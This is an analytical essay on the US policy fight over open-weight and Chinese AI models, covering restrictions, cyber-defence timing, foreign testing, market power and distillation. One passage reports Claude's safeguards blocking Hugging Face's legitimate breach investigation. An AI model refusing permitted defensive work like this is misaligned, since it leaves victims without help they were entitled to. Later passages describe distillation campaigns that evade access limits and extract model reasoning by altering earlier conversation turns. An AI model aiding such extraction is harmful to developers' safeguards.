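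The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring an inventory of the AI components in a product, and starting an American open-weight programme, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These restrictions are narrower than the general ban that Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) opposes on the grounds that it would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. A rule for federal contractors could reduce the government's exposure without depriving start-ups of cheap models. It would do nothing about attackers, as Amodei's argument implies.

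The chairmen also found that the United States lacked an open-weight model competitive in price and performance. Eleven days later Amazon published Ergo, which came fairly close to Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's general index, although the index does not measure price.

### What each party stands to gain

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted in The Decoder, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power, and nearly everyone in it does have something to gain.

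| Party | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Led the July letter | Sells chips to the many companies that run open models, few of which could design their own |
| Companies that build on other developers' models, such as Replit and DoorDash | Signed | Get cheaper models and more bargaining power |
| OpenAI | Signed late | Sells closed models, but would also suffer if the government decided which models companies may offer |
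| Anthropic | Did not sign; wants mandatory tests | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones, and is preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Chinese developers | Publish weights | Attract foreign customers, investors and staff |
| University researchers | Mostly support open weights | Need weights for their own work |

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that the signatories' talk of democracy and American leadership is entirely sincere. NVIDIA's stake has also grown because, Gladstein reports, it acquired Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models. Artzi discloses that he works for Google DeepMind as well as Cornell. The chairmen have no product to sell, but their warning that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview at building exploits relies on a test by Anthropic, which sells models.

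Public accounts conflict on what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in private. The New York Times reported that both had pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Amodei denies seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category. That doesn't rule out measures against particular companies, and he openly asks for some against distillation, so he and the newspaper may both be right. The Axios source's account is harder to reconcile with his denial, unless the proposals came from others.

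### Does wide access help defenders more?

The signatories say it does, at least for hacking. Amodei thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". Much depends on how fast each side can use what a model finds.

Suppose that a new open-weight model lets attackers turn a software flaw into a working attack in 2 days instead of 60, and lets the program's maintainer repair it in 1 day instead of 10. Users take up to 30 days to install the repair. Without the model, even the slowest users are safe by day 40, 20 days before the attack works. With it, the slowest users are safe on day 31, but the attack works from day 2, so they are exposed for about four weeks. Although both sides have the same model, users still take just as long to install the repair.

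Defenders would do better if their programs updated themselves within hours, or if they got the model a few months before attackers did. Anthropic gave selected defenders this head start with Mythos Preview, but the drawback is that someone has to choose them. Claude's safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in to its systems because they treated "reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one", as Hugging Face put it in a quote published by Brookings. A developer could fix this by letting victims use a less restricted model, but it would have to approve them within hours of an attack.

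On the other side, the House chairmen cite an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use such models. But DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so open weights made a difference only if the attacker ran a private copy or used a copy on a service that did not monitor its users.

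The signatories give no comparable account of how wide access would help defenders in biology. Vaccines take longer to distribute than software updates, so Amodei's worry about timing is reasonable. But he presents the danger as a possibility and has not shown that current models could help make a biological weapon. He hopes that tests before release will answer the question. Those tests could show how much a model would help an attacker, but they would not measure how quickly hospitals, vaccine makers or software users would respond, and the comparison depends on both.

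### Can testing bind foreign developers?

Amodei acknowledges that testing would work only if it were global and even the Chinese Communist Party took part. American law can apply to Meta and Amazon before they publish, but not to Moonshot, a Chinese company. The White House scheme depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that," according to a person familiar with the discussions quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

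The American and British governments can test a Chinese model without its developer's cooperation if the developer offers it as a service before releasing the weights. Their institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3 a few days before its weights came out, but they had no power to delay the release, whatever they found. Putting a developer on the Entity List does not prevent publication either. The House chairmen note that Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and that Americans downloaded its models. NVIDIA, an American company, released the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used in its investigation.

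A mandatory test for American developers alone could make matters worse, because if it kept an American model off the market, people would download a Chinese one of similar ability. A commentary in Just Security argues that most governments and universities will never be able to build frontier models and will adapt open ones, so shutting down American open-weight development would steer them towards Chinese models. The test would still matter when an American model was well ahead of any published Chinese model, because the delay would keep a new ability out of attackers' hands for some time.

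Beijing could impose tests itself. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop companies from publishing weights, so it must have judged the risk of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. He reads Xi Jinping's July speech, which praised open source but also called for security and control, as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance the two. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change its mind, but he does not expect fear of dissidents to do so, because the state already watches its citizens' communications closely.

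Amodei is optimistic about biology in particular, since a pandemic would harm China too. An agreement limited to biological weapons would be easier to reach than one on all AI risks, because neither government gains from letting strangers make a virus. An agreement on hacking would be harder, because both governments do it themselves. No agreement like this exists yet. A Chinese ban on publishing models would also end the supply of the best open-weight models, which many of the letter's signatories rely on.

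### Do open weights spread power if training stays expensive?

Artzi doubts that the comparison with open-source software holds. Volunteers can write free software with little more than their own time, but training a large model takes a great deal of hardware and electricity, so somebody has to pay for each new version. The AI Frontiers essay concedes that only a few well-funded firms may be able to build frontier models, and that these firms may share them only for a time. Meta, for example, published no weights for more than a year when its strategy changed.

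Open weights therefore spread control over the use of a model much more than control over what developers build next. Control over use is still valuable, because a company with a downloaded model can refuse a price increase or a change in the terms, and many hosts can offer the same model. Amodei worries that released weights can't be recalled, but this also protects these users, because a developer that could recall dangerous weights could also recall useful ones from a customer it disliked.

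Some of the power may also move to chip makers and cloud companies. Artzi points out that if hundreds of companies run open models, none may be large enough to design its own chips. They would then all have to buy chips from NVIDIA or rent them from a cloud company. Customers would have more models to choose from, but not necessarily more chips.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, fears that open weights will discourage companies from building frontier models at all. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes him as calling them "inherently decelerationist". For example, if a hypothetical model costs $5 billion to build and earns $1 billion a month until a free equivalent appears, its developer makes a $2 billion profit with a seven-month lead but loses $2 billion with a three-month lead. Ball thinks the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure.

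The Center replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Customers also pay for reliability, support and the software around the model, so they do not all leave as soon as a free model catches up. The evidence so far favours the Center. Axios reported in July that businesses kept paying high prices for Anthropic's models, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. Some people would not mind if Ball were right. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition for tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development.

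### Does distillation make open models depend on closed ones?

If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American models, their models cannot replace closed ones as an independent source of AI. The September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, which together obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

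The billions of tokens in the advisory could have shaped some of the models' most valuable skills, because developers use relatively little data in post-training, where models learn to reason and act as agents. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples for one stage of R1, or about 4 billion tokens, assuming 5,000 tokens per sample. Billions of tokens cannot account for everything the models know, however. AMD trained even its three-billion-parameter Instella on more than 4 trillion tokens, about a thousand times the estimate for that stage of R1.

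The evidence about particular models is weaker. When Kratsios accused Moonshot, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT. Artzi notes that some people doubt the accusations because of the timing and the limits of the technique, while others have found evidence for them. The agencies can see account records that outsiders can't, so their claim that the companies collected the data deserves more weight than their judgement of how much it helped.

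Both camps accept ordinary distillation. The signatories call it a widely used technique and want the government to deal with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei says he agrees. The advisory calls distillation legitimate and objects to false accounts, hidden routes and attempts to get around access limits. The distinction is hard to enforce. In AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares the search for illicit requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

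Critics also say that closed developers are in a weak position to complain about others borrowing from their models. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. Borrowing also happens in the other direction, as Anysphere has acknowledged that it built a Cursor product on a model from Moonshot. But Moonshot had published those weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models with Claude.

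Amodei believes that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. If so, developers who lose access to closed models should start to fall further behind. Zhou describes how Anthropic tightened its defences in October, for instance by preventing users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only about three months behind in early December, but Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before October. The new chip rule will make this prediction harder to test, because a wider gap in 2027 could mean that Chinese developers had lost their source of training data, their computing power, or both.
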